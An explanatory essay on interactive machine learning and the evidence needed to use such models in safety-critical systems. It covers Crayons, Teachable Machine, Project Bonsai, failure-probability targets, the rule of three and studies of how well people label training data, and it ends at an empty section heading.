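# Interactive machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems

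## How people train a model step by step, and what makes a system safety-critical

In interactive machine learning, a person builds a model (a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules) by inspecting what it does, correcting it, and seeing the effect of each correction almost at once. For example, Crayons, a research prototype from 2003, lets someone with no knowledge of machine learning train software to pick out a hand in a photograph. She brushes a few strokes over the hand and a few over the background, and the software labels every pixel as one or the other. If most of the labels are right but some along the edges of the hand are wrong, she adds strokes there. The software then retrains and redraws the picture, and she looks for remaining errors.

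Teams that build models in the ordinary way go through a similar loop, but much more slowly. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a survey of research on the people who train such systems, describes machine learning specialists who were clustering protein structures for biochemists. The specialists computed a clustering and called a meeting, where the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then adjusted the settings and computed a new clustering for the next meeting. Eventually they grew frustrated and wrote algorithms that let a person try many clusterings in a single sitting.

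Amershi and colleagues describe the model updates in interactive machine learning as rapid, focused and incremental: the model changes immediately in response to a person's input, only one aspect of it changes, and the change is small. In a note, they add that the person must be consciously trying to improve the learner. Someone who presses "like" on a film so that a recommender will offer more of the same is therefore training it interactively, but someone whose click history a website mines without her knowledge is not. The distinction is blurry because it depends on intentions, and many people press "like" just because they liked the film. It still matters when lives depend on the result, because an employer can prepare a person who knows she is teaching the model and can later ask her why she made a correction.

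Updating a model within seconds often means accepting a less accurate one, as Amershi and colleagues acknowledge, though more rounds can recover some of the lost accuracy. They also point out that the person and the model influence each other so closely that researchers struggle to tell whether a failure came from the interface, the algorithm or the combination of the two. This is mostly a nuisance for researchers when the system recommends music, but when it controls a car's brakes, someone has to find the cause, ideally before the fault leads to an accident.

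### Who picks the next example

Writers in the field use related terms loosely. *Interactive Machine Learning*, a literature review by Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), defines its subject as "an active machine learning technique", although active learning has a narrower meaning. In active learning, the algorithm selects which examples a person should label from an unlabelled pool, often those the model is least certain about. This can reduce the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy.

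In machine teaching, a domain expert controls the lessons. This is someone who knows the work the system is for, such as a doctor or an air traffic controller, but who need not know machine learning. The expert chooses the examples, or breaks the task into steps and teaches each one separately. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, note that much of this approach comes from programming, including its modular design and version control. They group machine teaching with active learning because in both the AI still makes the decisions and the person's input only guides it. They describe interactive machine learning as a shift towards greater human involvement, with shared control of the learning. In interactive machine learning, the person decides what to correct in response to what the model has just done.

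With the photograph of the hand, active learning software would highlight a doubtful patch of pixels and ask the user which class it belongs to. A machine teacher might first train the software to find skin and then, separately, to tell hands from faces. The user in the opening example instead paints where she sees a mistake.

These arrangements leave different gaps in what a model learns. An algorithm that selects only uncertain cases will tend to miss those where the model is confident but wrong. An expert who plans the lessons will leave out any situation she did not think of. In interactive machine learning, an error remains if nobody notices it on the screen. These differences do not make any one arrangement safer in general, and real projects combine them. An engineer who wants to know what a model has never learned should start by asking who chose its examples.

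### Before release and after it

In a design-time loop, people's corrections shape a model before its release. Supervising the released system is a different job, even if the same person does both. An operator who overrules a released system changes the immediate outcome, but she can change the model only if it is still learning. A frozen model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during use, so earlier tests still describe it a year later. If the model keeps learning, each override may alter how it responds to later inputs, including inputs that nobody has checked.

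Amershi and colleagues describe ordinary machine learning as development followed by use, and interactive machine learning as both at the same time. This suits a user who is tuning a recommender to her own taste. In an aircraft, it would mean flying with a model that differs from the one the engineers tested. But the method does not require learning to continue after release. A team can make all its corrections during development, freeze the model, and then test it for as long as it likes.

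The phrase "human-in-the-loop" covers all of these cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the phrase is often backwards, because in many systems the AI is in the human's loop. In one of their examples, a system recommends videos and a person corrects its choices. The system takes the corrections into account but still selects what to show. In the other, a doctor prescribes oral steroids for knee pain in a patient with diabetes, and software suggests that she reconsider. The doctor may keep the prescription because she considers the pain more urgent, or change it because she hadn't known about the diabetes. She makes the decision either way, and she was already treating patients before the software was introduced.

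Their practical point is that the two kinds of system need different evidence. Accuracy on past data may be a fair measure of the recommender, but it is a poor measure of the doctor and her software together. Evaluating them means finding out whether patients do better, and whether they would do just as well with the software switched off. This seems right, though systems are harder to classify than the argument suggests. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation even though, in their own description, humans confirm the transactions that the software flags, so one could as easily say that the humans decide. The distinction also concerns the system in use, not how people trained the model, so a design-time loop can come before either kind.

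### What "safety-critical" means

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Its examples include flight controls, train brakes, radiation therapy machines, reactor shutdown systems and emergency call systems.

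Safety is a matter of degree. Engineers define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they consider a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so the same aircraft may face one standard in commercial service and another in military service. Many industries express the requirement as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. In an example from the National Academies, traffic lights at a junction could need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. Established engineering has done very well by these standards. In 2022 the fatality risk in commercial jet aviation was 0.11 per million flights, which means a person could take a flight every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

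*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives numerical targets for the probability of failures in individual systems on large aircraft, based on how severe the effects would be. A catastrophic failure, one that would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

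The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure by starting from a limit of one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that limit, or one accident in a billion hours. The FAA traces the values to the Concorde programme and does not present them as accident-rate goals. Meeting the figure is not enough by itself. The regulator will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and it does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

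### What a run without failures proves

How much testing would it take to show that a system meets such a target? The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose that each trial fails with probability $p$ and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty, so

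$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, pressed it on surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death, and gave it for $n$ above 30. Eypasch and colleagues credit the rule to Hanley, a Canadian statistician, whose paper of 1983 bore the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

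In interactive training, a user might train an image classifier over 15 rounds. In each round she adds a few labelled examples, the software retrains the classifier, and she checks 20 randomly drawn outputs and finds no errors. After she has checked 300 outputs this way, the rule of three seems to put the error rate at 3/300, or 1%, at most.

The 300 checks bound the average error rate of fifteen different models at about 1%, because the model changed in every round and each version got 20 checks. Only the last 20 checks tested the model she is going to release. With so few trials the exact formula is better than the shortcut, and it gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%, on that model's error rate. If the first fourteen models were faultless and the fifteenth got 14% of its outputs wrong, she would still see a clean record one time in twenty. If she retrains once more after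 the last check, she has no checks of the released model at all.

Even the 14% figure assumes that she fixed the number of rounds beforehand. If she keeps correcting until a batch comes back clean, a bad model has many chances to pass. A model with a 14% error rate has a one-in-twenty chance of a clean batch, but over fifteen batches the chance of at least one clean batch is slightly better than even. Reusing the same 20 images would weaken the check further, since her corrections would come to fit those images. The images must also be drawn at random, and people don't naturally correct a model that way. Most users of Crayons said they concentrated on finding the parts of the picture that the software had got wrong. This is a sensible way to teach a model, but an error bound can't be calculated from examples chosen that way.

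A Bayesian statistician, who combines prior knowledge with the data, could give the 280 earlier checks some weight instead of discarding them. The updates are supposed to be small, so the fifteenth model probably resembles the fourteenth. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends this sort of approach for events that have not yet occurred, on the ground that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The argument is persuasive where the prior knowledge is good. Here it would rest on the assumption that a small update to the model changes its behaviour only slightly, which a safety engineer would want to see demonstrated. For an image classifier, it is easier to freeze the model, draw 300 fresh outputs and check those.

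That option is not available at the limits the FAA sets for aviation. The table applies the rule of three to each limit, treating every flight hour as one trial.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
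| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate three billion hours. The model would have to stay unchanged throughout, because each update would make it a different model and restart the count.

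Even for conventional equipment, aircraft makers reach one failure in a billion hours through development assurance and redundancy rather than testing alone. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for complex systems, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a disciplined process that identifies the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. Redundancy provides much of the remaining reliability. Suppose that a component fails once in 10,000 hours, and that an independent monitor misses one such failure in 100,000. Multiplying the two rates shows that the combination fails about once in a billion hours, without a test of that length.

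Redundancy of this kind is probably the most promising way to make a learned component reliable enough, because learning alone falls far short. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, while critical subsystems must have failure rates below one in a billion. They judge this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, because misreading a photograph does not necessarily cause an accident, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

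The weak point of the redundancy argument is its assumption that the component and its monitor fail independently. Their failure probabilities can be multiplied only if that is true. The FAA warns that it may not be true in practice and asks for specific studies of it. Interactive training can also make failures less independent, because if the same expert corrects both the component and the monitor, neither may be trained for a situation she never thought of.

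## Crayons and the commercial tools that let users train a model

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen built Crayons at Brigham Young University for people who design camera-based interfaces, such as a display that follows the dot of a laser pointer as if it were a mouse. Anyone can find the red dot in the camera's picture, but writing a program to find it is hard because the laser overloads the camera, other red objects come into view and cheap cameras add noise. Fails and Olsen report in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003) that adjusting a hand-written classifier (a program that sorts inputs, here pixels, into classes) could take weeks or months. They wanted designers who knew nothing about image processing to be able to do the job in minutes.

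The designer first loads photographs of the situations in which the interface will work. She names the classes, gives each a colour and starts painting on the first photograph. Crayons lays the classifier's output over it as a see-through tint, so she sees the photograph, her strokes and the result together. In Fails and Olsen's example, a few strokes produced a classifier that labelled too much of a hand as background. The designer painted skin over the missed parts. The next classifier found most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin, and a third round of strokes corrected that.

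As the second round shows, a correction in one place can cause an error in another, so she has to keep looking at the whole picture. Correcting the next photograph may also change the classifier's output on those she has already finished, which is why Fails and Olsen have her review all of them.

### Why speed dictated the algorithm

Fails and Olsen set a limit of one to three seconds for each retraining, so that waiting would not distract the designer from her problem. This limit was tight for the amount of data. Twenty photographs of 320 by 240 pixels contain more than 1.5 million pixels in total. Designers painted only where they saw a need, which in practice kept the number of examples to around 100,000. The learner had to process about 175 numbers, called features, for each example.

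Six of these features are the pixel's own red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness values. They are sensitive to noise and can't distinguish a small spot from a large patch of the same colour. Crayons therefore adds the same six values for each of the eight neighbouring pixels. It also adds the sums of each value over nine blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, nine blocks of 9 by 9, and the surrounding 27 by 27 area. That makes 28 regions and 168 features, close to the total that Fails and Olsen give.

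Adding up the pixels in every block would take too long. Crayons instead computes a table for each colour value, in which the entry $I(x,y)$ is the sum over all pixels above and to the left of that point, including the point itself. The sum over a rectangle from just past $(x_1,y_1)$ up to $(x_2,y_2)$ is then

$$I(x_2,y_2) - I(x_1,y_2) - I(x_2,y_1) + I(x_1,y_1),$$

which takes four look-ups however large the rectangle is.

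Only three to fifteen of the features matter for any given problem, and the designer doesn't know which, so the algorithm has to find them. This requirement and the time limit ruled out most of the standard methods of 2003. Neural networks took far too long to train. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new pixel the class of the most similar example, needs almost no training but treats irrelevant features like relevant ones. Comparing 77,000 pixels with 100,000 examples would also take 7.7 billion comparisons per picture, and the finished classifier had a quarter of a second for each picture. Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, selects features well but trained too slowly.

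Fails and Olsen chose decision trees, which classify a pixel by applying a series of tests, such as whether its hue is below a threshold. To pick a test, the algorithm measures how mixed the resulting groups would be. One common measure is the probability that two pixels drawn at random from a group, putting the first one back, belong to different classes. Suppose the designer has painted 50 pixels of hand and 50 of background, which gives a measure of 0.5. If a test puts 45 hand pixels and 5 background pixels in one group, and 5 hand pixels and 45 background pixels in the other, the measure falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in both groups. The algorithm picks the test that lowers the measure most, then repeats the search inside each group. It never picks a feature that doesn't separate the classes, so training also selects the features.

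Even this was too slow, because the best threshold for a feature could be any of its values among the painted pixels. Crayons tries only the middle fifth of the values. Each question in the tree then divides the pixels into two roughly equal groups, so about 17 successive questions can separate 100,000 examples. Fails and Olsen compared this shortcut with a search through all the thresholds and found that it gave comparable results with much shallower trees. They concede that the shortcut lowers the quality of the tree, but argue that designers make up for it by correcting more often.

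This is a reasonable trade-off for a design tool, but it depends on the designer being there. Fails and Olsen require the classifier only to match her examples quickly, not to predict what she would want in situations she has not shown it. If it fails on a new photograph, she paints a correction. Their companion paper, also from 2003 and called *Interactive Machine Learning* like the later review, does require a classifier that generalises well. A safety engineer would insist on that requirement because she worries about the situations nobody painted.

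Fails and Olsen suggest a remedy that would suit the designer better. Once she is satisfied, a slower method can train a more robust classifier offline, using her strokes and the output she has approved. The quick loop then collects labels, and speed no longer limits the choice of algorithm. But she has not inspected the new classifier, so it needs its own tests. Any error she overlooked when approving the output also becomes a training label.

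### What the trial measured

Fails and Olsen timed Crayons on four problems they had already solved by ordinary programming. They assembled training photographs for each and labelled every pixel by hand. A special version of Crayons compared each new classifier's output with these labels, and five briefly trained users worked until the classifier matched the labels on 98% of the pixels.

| Object to find | Fastest user (min:sec) | Slowest user | Average |
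|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

Fails and Olsen estimate that training a model with Crayons is at least a thousand times faster than programming one by hand. They admit that five users are too few for statistical significance, and they base their figure for hand programming on experience rather than a timed comparison. But the difference between minutes and weeks is so large that better data probably wouldn't reverse the result.

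The 98% mark is weaker evidence than it looks. Two per cent of a picture this size is about 1,500 pixels, and a laser spot is probably much smaller, so a classifier that labelled every pixel as background would pass. This may help to explain how someone finished in eleven seconds. For a small but important object, a useful score would have to count missed objects separately from false alarms. Users also trained their classifiers on the same hand-labelled photographs that were used for scoring. There was no held-out test set (data kept apart from training and used only to measure performance), so the score doesn't measure how well the classifiers would have done in a different room.

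Users who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than those who painted a lot before first checking the result. Some painted carelessly, which did no harm in these tasks, though Fails and Olsen warn that it could.

### Knowing when to stop

The users in this trial knew when to stop because the software compared their work with a complete set of correct labels. A designer with a new problem has no such set, and ordinary Crayons gave her no other sign that she had finished, nor did it suggest which pixels to label next. Pace worked on both limitations in *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at the same university.

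Pace compared seven active learning techniques for choosing pixels, both in simulation and with users. The three he had designed for Crayons did about as well as the others with much less computation. He also proposed a display that gives an overview of the system's "confusion". For the stopping problem, he compared four ways of estimating the classifier's accuracy. The three traditional methods were ineffective in Crayons. The fourth, which reused the calculations behind his three selection techniques, was the best guide to completion, both in simulation and with users.

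Traditional estimates of accuracy might fail here. Cross-validation, a common one, holds back some of the labelled examples, trains on the rest and tests the result on those held back. In Crayons, a held-back pixel usually lies in the same brush stroke as pixels used for training, so it is almost a copy of them and the estimate comes out too high. The position of the strokes can also make the estimate too low. Suppose edges make up a tenth of a picture, and the classifier gets 15% of the edge pixels wrong and none of the others. The true error rate is 1.5%, but a user who checks only the edges will see an error rate of 15%.

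In a later talk at Microsoft Research, Olsen observed that putting a user in a tight loop changes the distribution of the training data. In *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification*, Levonian and Lee simulated a user labelling documents and showed a resulting trade-off between improving the classifier and getting an unbiased estimate of its performance. When relevant documents were rare, letting the user search for them by keyword gave the classifier a good start without harming its performance on other documents. But documents found by keyword are not a random sample, so they can't be used directly to test the classifier.

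A designer can avoid the conflict by labelling one set of pixels to train the classifier and another to test it. Under the rule of three, a 1% bound on the error rate takes 300 random checks. At a second per pixel, these would take five minutes, about as long as the average user needed to train the skin classifier. The result would still hold only for the collection of photographs she sampled.

Other tools help the user to judge progress by showing where the model has few similar examples to learn from. *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets* (Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues, 2015) describes BrainCel, which colours each row of a spreadsheet by its average distance from the most similar rows. A row far from its nearest neighbours turns red to mark low confidence. This would alert a user to an unfamiliar case, which is valuable, but it doesn't detect a familiar case with the wrong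 label, because a row with close neighbours turns green even if the model has learned the wrong value from them.

Pace's estimate may have a similar weakness, because it reuses the calculations of active learning and could miss errors the model makes confidently. That is tolerable when users rely on the estimate only to decide when to stop painting. Using it as evidence that a system is safe would also require a test that doesn't depend on the model's own confidence.

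### University prototypes and commercial products

Much of interactive machine learning came from universities, although most people encounter it in commercial software. In 2001, two years before Crayons, Malcolm Ware and four colleagues published a tool in which users drew the classifier themselves. It is part of Weka, a collection of machine learning software from the University of Waikato in New Zealand.

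As Ware explains in *userClassifier*, the tool's documentation, the user picks two attributes of the data and sees every example as a point on a scatter plot. She draws a polygon around some of the points, which creates a split in a decision tree between the points inside and those outside. She can then split either group again using a different pair of attributes, or have an algorithm build that part of the tree.

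Ware's user draws by eye the kind of rules that the algorithm in Crayons calculates. She can explain every rule, which would help anyone who has to review the model later. But she can look at only two attributes at a time, and the 175 features in Crayons would give her 15,225 pairs to examine. Fails and Olsen avoided this problem by asking the user for examples and having the algorithm work out the rules. Nearly all the later tools in this section work the same way.

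In *PaintingClass*, Teoh and Ma (2003) of the University of California, Davis, presented another system for building decision trees by hand. They meant it for exploring data as well as for classification, since a drawing of the tree can reveal a good deal about the data. Dudley and Kristensson's *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* counts the work of Ware's group and of Fails and Olsen among the field's early efforts.

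At about the time of Crayons, Apple's Mail program already had a junk filter that learned from the messages a user marked, so companies were not simply copying Crayons. Recommenders that learn from likes and dislikes work in a similar way, and the feedback buttons in chatbots do so more loosely. In these products, users judge one item at a time. Someone using a film recommender sees the next list of films but not the model, so she can't tell which of her earlier judgments produced a bad suggestion. She can skip the suggestion, and few people would want a more elaborate tool to fix it.

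Google's Teachable Machine, released in 2017 and expanded in 2019, is closer to Crayons. It runs in a web browser. To train it to recognise two gestures, the user holds down a button while making the first gesture in front of a webcam, then does the same for the second. The software collects the frames as examples, trains a classifier and shows its confidence in each class in real time. If the classifier confuses the two gestures, the user records more frames and retrains it.

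Teachable Machine uses a neural network, the kind of model that Fails and Olsen had rejected as too slow. Google avoided the slow training by starting with a network already trained on a large collection of pictures. That network turns each webcam frame into a list of numbers, and the user's examples train only a small classifier on those numbers. This approach, called transfer learning, made quick training practical for many kinds of images, including ones that can't be sorted by colour alone.

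The original network also limits what the user can correct. If it produces nearly the same numbers for two objects, she can't teach the model to tell them apart by adding more examples, and nothing on the screen shows her why. In a safety-critical project, engineers would have to examine the original network and its training data as well as the user's examples.

Teachable Machine sets aside 15% of the images in each class for testing. But when the images come from a webcam, many test frames are from the same second of video as training frames, which repeats the problem of the shared brush stroke. A high score may therefore show little more than that the classifier can recognise one user in one setting.

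Lobe, a start-up that Microsoft bought in 2018, offered a similar loop for photographs. The user sorted her pictures into labelled groups, and the program trained a model on her computer without further instructions. She could then point a camera at something and mark the prediction as right or wrong, and the program added the picture to the training examples. Microsoft released Lobe as a free desktop program in 2020 and has since stopped developing it.

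### Project Bonsai and industrial control

Microsoft went further with Bonsai, another start-up it bought in 2018. Project Bonsai let engineers train controllers for industrial machines, where a bad decision can ruin a batch of product or damage equipment. It used reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Trial and error on a real machine would be expensive and possibly dangerous, so engineers had to supply a simulator.

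She then listed what the controller could measure and adjust, and stated the goals in a purpose-built language with terms such as "drive" and "avoid". Microsoft's teaching example was a small robot that balances a ball on a plate. The engineer would tell the software to drive the ball towards the centre and avoid the region near the edge. She could also divide a larger task into skills, train each one separately and add a component that chose between them.

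Lessons set the conditions under which the controller practised. In the ball example, an engineer could begin with a ball at rest near the centre, then widen the range to include balls that were already rolling or differed in size. The software worked out the reward from the goals and ran the simulator repeatedly. The domain expert contributed knowledge about which situations are hard and in what order to learn them, without having to label examples.

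This was closer to machine teaching than to interactive machine learning in the strict sense, because a training run could take hours and the engineer did not see the effect of a changed lesson immediately. "Avoid" was also a goal that the learner pursued but was not guaranteed to achieve. The simulated ball fell off the plate many times during training, and a controller that had learned to keep the ball away from the edge in simulation might still let it reach the edge on a real plate with more friction.

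When Microsoft announced the purchase of Bonsai, it reported that Siemens experts with no background in AI had trained a model to calibrate a machine tool 30 times faster than the traditional approach. PepsiCo tried Bonsai on the extruders that make Cheetos, which need frequent adjustment to keep the product consistent. The Siemens figure comes from Bonsai's buyer rather than an independent source. It measures an impressive saving of time, but not how often the calibration was wrong or how the model behaved outside the conditions in its lessons, both of which a safety assessor would need to know.

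Microsoft closed Project Bonsai in 2023, five years after buying it. Plants that still relied on controllers trained with Bonsai could no longer use the tool to revise the lessons. This would be a more serious problem for an aircraft than for a snack factory, because an aircraft can stay in service for decades. Its maker would have to keep the lessons, the simulator and the training software working for that long, or give up retraining.

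### What the tools take for granted

Crayons and its consumer successors work because the user can see an error as soon as it happens. A mislabelled patch of skin appears in the wrong colour, and a misrecognised gesture moves the wrong bar on the screen. But even in Crayons, the designer can see errors only in the photographs she has loaded. Fails and Olsen advise her to include varied lighting, and varied skin colours for a skin tracker, but say careful planning is not essential because she can add images later. If she leaves out dark skin, the first person to notice may be a user whose hand the interface fails to detect.

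In a camera interface, this omission is unfair and annoying, but the designer can correct it by adding photographs and repainting. If a system that stops a machine when a hand comes too close had the same omission, someone could lose a finger, and adding the photographs afterwards would protect only the next person. The tools also make mistakes easy to undo. Crayons has a transparent crayon that erases a stray stroke, and a junk filter puts messages in a folder from which the user can retrieve them. But erasing a stroke only changes the model and can't undo anything the model has already caused.

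Bonsai confined mistakes during training to a simulator, where they did little harm. This is probably the most useful idea that a safety-critical project could borrow from these products, though the resulting evidence is only as good as the simulator. An engineer watching a simulated run also can't see errors that the simulator can't produce.

The tools also leave the user to decide whether the model is good enough. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011), a study of people building systems to analyse gestures, points out that users decide how to improve a model by assessing it themselves. Someone who is training a gesture controller for her own use knows better than anyone else whether it does what she wants, and if she is wrong, she bears the consequences. The designer of a train's braking system is judging on behalf of passengers who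 cannot assess the model themselves. They need evidence that someone else can check, beyond the designer's own satisfaction with the model.

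## Experiments on how well people teach a learning system

Many active learning algorithms treat the person as an oracle, a source of labels that are always right. Crayons and Teachable Machine also rely on their users' judgment, since a correction helps only if the user notices the error and knows the right answer. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them a model to train, or one that only appeared to learn from them. Most participants were students or crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online).

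### Giving reasons as well as labels

Someone who moves an email to the right folder usually knows why it belongs there, but most programs record only the folder. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) tested a program that also accepted reasons. For each message, it displayed the ten words that had most influenced its choice of folder. The user could add words, delete them or give them more weight. The program then re-sorted the inbox and marked in red every message whose predicted folder had changed.

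Stumpf and colleagues recruited 43 students with no background in computer science, and had usable logs from 30 of them after some files became corrupted. The 1,151 messages came from employees of Enron, an energy company, who had filed them in five folders. The researchers first trained the program on 50 messages, then gave each student 40 minutes to work through another 50, and used the remaining 1,051 for testing.

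The program built a second classifier from the words the student chose. It scored an unread message for each folder by adding the weights of that folder's words that appeared in it, and used the gap between the two highest scores as its measure of confidence. The program then added the ten messages with the widest gaps to the training set, labelling each with its highest-scoring folder. A student who chose the word "bankrupt" could therefore indirectly label messages she had never opened, correctly or incorrectly.

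A comparison classifier learned from the same messages, using the employees' own folder choices and none of the students' words. Learning from the students' labels and words together gave higher accuracy for 18 of the 30 students (60%). A fair coin gives 18 or more heads in 30 tosses about 18% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that reasons help the typical teacher. The range of outcomes, from a loss of 46% to a gain of 54%, is more informative. Students who took longer between messages tended to do better.

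The students chose the same folder as the employees only 64.2% of the time. They were filing strangers' mail, so this figure probably understates how well people sort their own. But labellers an engineer hires from outside a trade are in a similar position.

Some of the losses may have come from the algorithm rather than the students. Stumpf and colleagues tracked the comparison classifier's accuracy for one student as its training set grew. Accuracy fluctuated wildly up to about 70 examples, and the 51st example made the classifier misfile almost every message from a folder it had been handling well. Twelve participants complained that a small change to one word could send most of the inbox to a single folder. At least while training data are scarce, a small correction can greatly change a model's behaviour, so checks of earlier versions are weak evidence about the final one.

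### Which examples to show, and when to stop

CueFlik is an image search tool that lets users define a visual category, such as product photos on a white background, by marking images as examples or counterexamples. It then ranks search results by how well they fit the category. *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009) examines which images CueFlik should show users while they train it.

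Twenty volunteers each trained two categories with each of five interfaces. One interface displayed the images CueFlik was most certain about, 42 that fitted the category and 42 that did not. The other four displayed the same number of images, selected to represent the full variety of each group. The researchers removed ten target images from the roughly 1,000 search results and gave them to the volunteers on paper. The score was the average rank the trained category would have given those targets, so lower is better.

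The overviews produced an average final rank of 178, compared with 223 for the high-certainty images, though volunteers spent 21 seconds longer on each task. The high-certainty images probably did worse because they resemble examples the model already has, so labelling them adds little. Consistent with this, the two overviews that grouped each image with near-duplicates did worse than the two that didn't. An earlier CueFlik study found no benefit from showing the images the model was least certain about, which is the usual choice in active learning.

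Volunteers also kept training after their model had stopped improving. With the overviews, they came close to their best result after an average of 108 seconds, at a rank of 128, then continued for another 89 seconds while the rank worsened to 178. They couldn't see the score, and one remarked that the system would start well and then get worse with more training.

In a safety-critical project, the last model is not necessarily the one to freeze. A team could save every version and compare them afterwards, but choosing the best of many versions on one set of images makes the chosen version look better than it is. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2022) recommends setting the test data aside early and using them only after performance on other data has levelled off.

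### When the teacher's standard changes

People often work out what a category means while they are labelling data. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. The teacher's standard changes while the data stay the same, whereas concept drift usually means that the world has changed and the old training data no longer represent it.

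The slides of a talk on this work, *better machine learning through data*, report that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. For six of the nine, the change was statistically significant on a test of symmetry, which compares the number of labels that moved in each direction. Random errors would move labels about equally in each direction, so these six experts had probably changed their standard.

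This limits what a test can measure. If an expert's first set of labels is the answer key, a model that reproduced her second set perfectly would score about 82%. Her second standard may also be better, because she has seen more cases by then, so forcing her to keep to the first would be a mistake. It is safer to record the standard she used for each label and revisit the old labels when her standard changes.

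Kulesza and colleagues built a tool for structured labelling, which lets a person sort items into groups within the main categories and tag each group, so that she can find her earlier decisions on similar cases. Across five experiments, they found that people labelled more consistently with it than with ordinary labelling. Amershi (2016) adds, in slides on the same work, that people preferred it.

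Fatigue can also change the labels people give. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels lengthened from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, though the increase was less clear for one of the three. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement between the labellers fell most steeply. Inattention is a more likely explanation than greater similarity between the texts in those batches, because agreement fell as the runs grew longer.

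*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes individual crowdworkers from a dataset in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 small photographs. Average accuracy was 94.9%. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. The researchers chose this case for its drift, so it doesn't show how common such declines are, but it shows that an average over a session can hide one.

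### Errors that nobody notices

Even an attentive teacher with a fixed standard can produce a skewed training set if she labels only the errors she sees. Suppose an engineer is training software to detect people in images from a driverless warehouse vehicle's camera. The software draws a box around each person it finds, and she checks 1,000 randomly chosen frames and corrects any errors.

| Situation | Frames | Model's errors | Errors she corrects | Share of frames | Share of corrections |
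|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary view | 900 | 18 | 18 | 90% | 49% |
| Glare from a window | 90 | 18 | 18 | 9% | 49% |
| Person lying behind a pallet | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1% | 3% |

In this invented example, the errors in the first two rows are easy to see because the software has drawn a box around a post or a reflection. In the third row, there is no box to direct her eye to the person on the floor, and she notices only one error in five.

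Glare accounts for nearly half of the corrections but only 9% of the frames. If the model retrains on the corrections alone, it may get worse at ordinary views, because the 882 ordinary frames it got right contribute no examples. She estimates the overall error rate at 37 in 1,000, close to the true figure of 41. But all four of the errors she missed involve people lying on the floor. Even if retraining fixes everything she corrected, the vehicle will still fail to detect people in that position.

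A statistician can undo part of the skew by weighting each correction by $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the chance that a frame of that kind ends up in the training set. A frame with a one-in-ten chance then counts ten times. This requires knowing $\pi$, and it can't help with a kind of error that the teacher never notices, for which $\pi$ is zero.

Labelling every frame in a random sample removes the skew but is inefficient for rare cases. People behind pallets appear in 1% of the frames, so collecting 300 such frames, enough for the rule of three to give a 1% bound, would require labelling about 30,000. Staging the scene with a dummy would take far less work, but someone has to anticipate the case.

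### How the model's output affects its teacher

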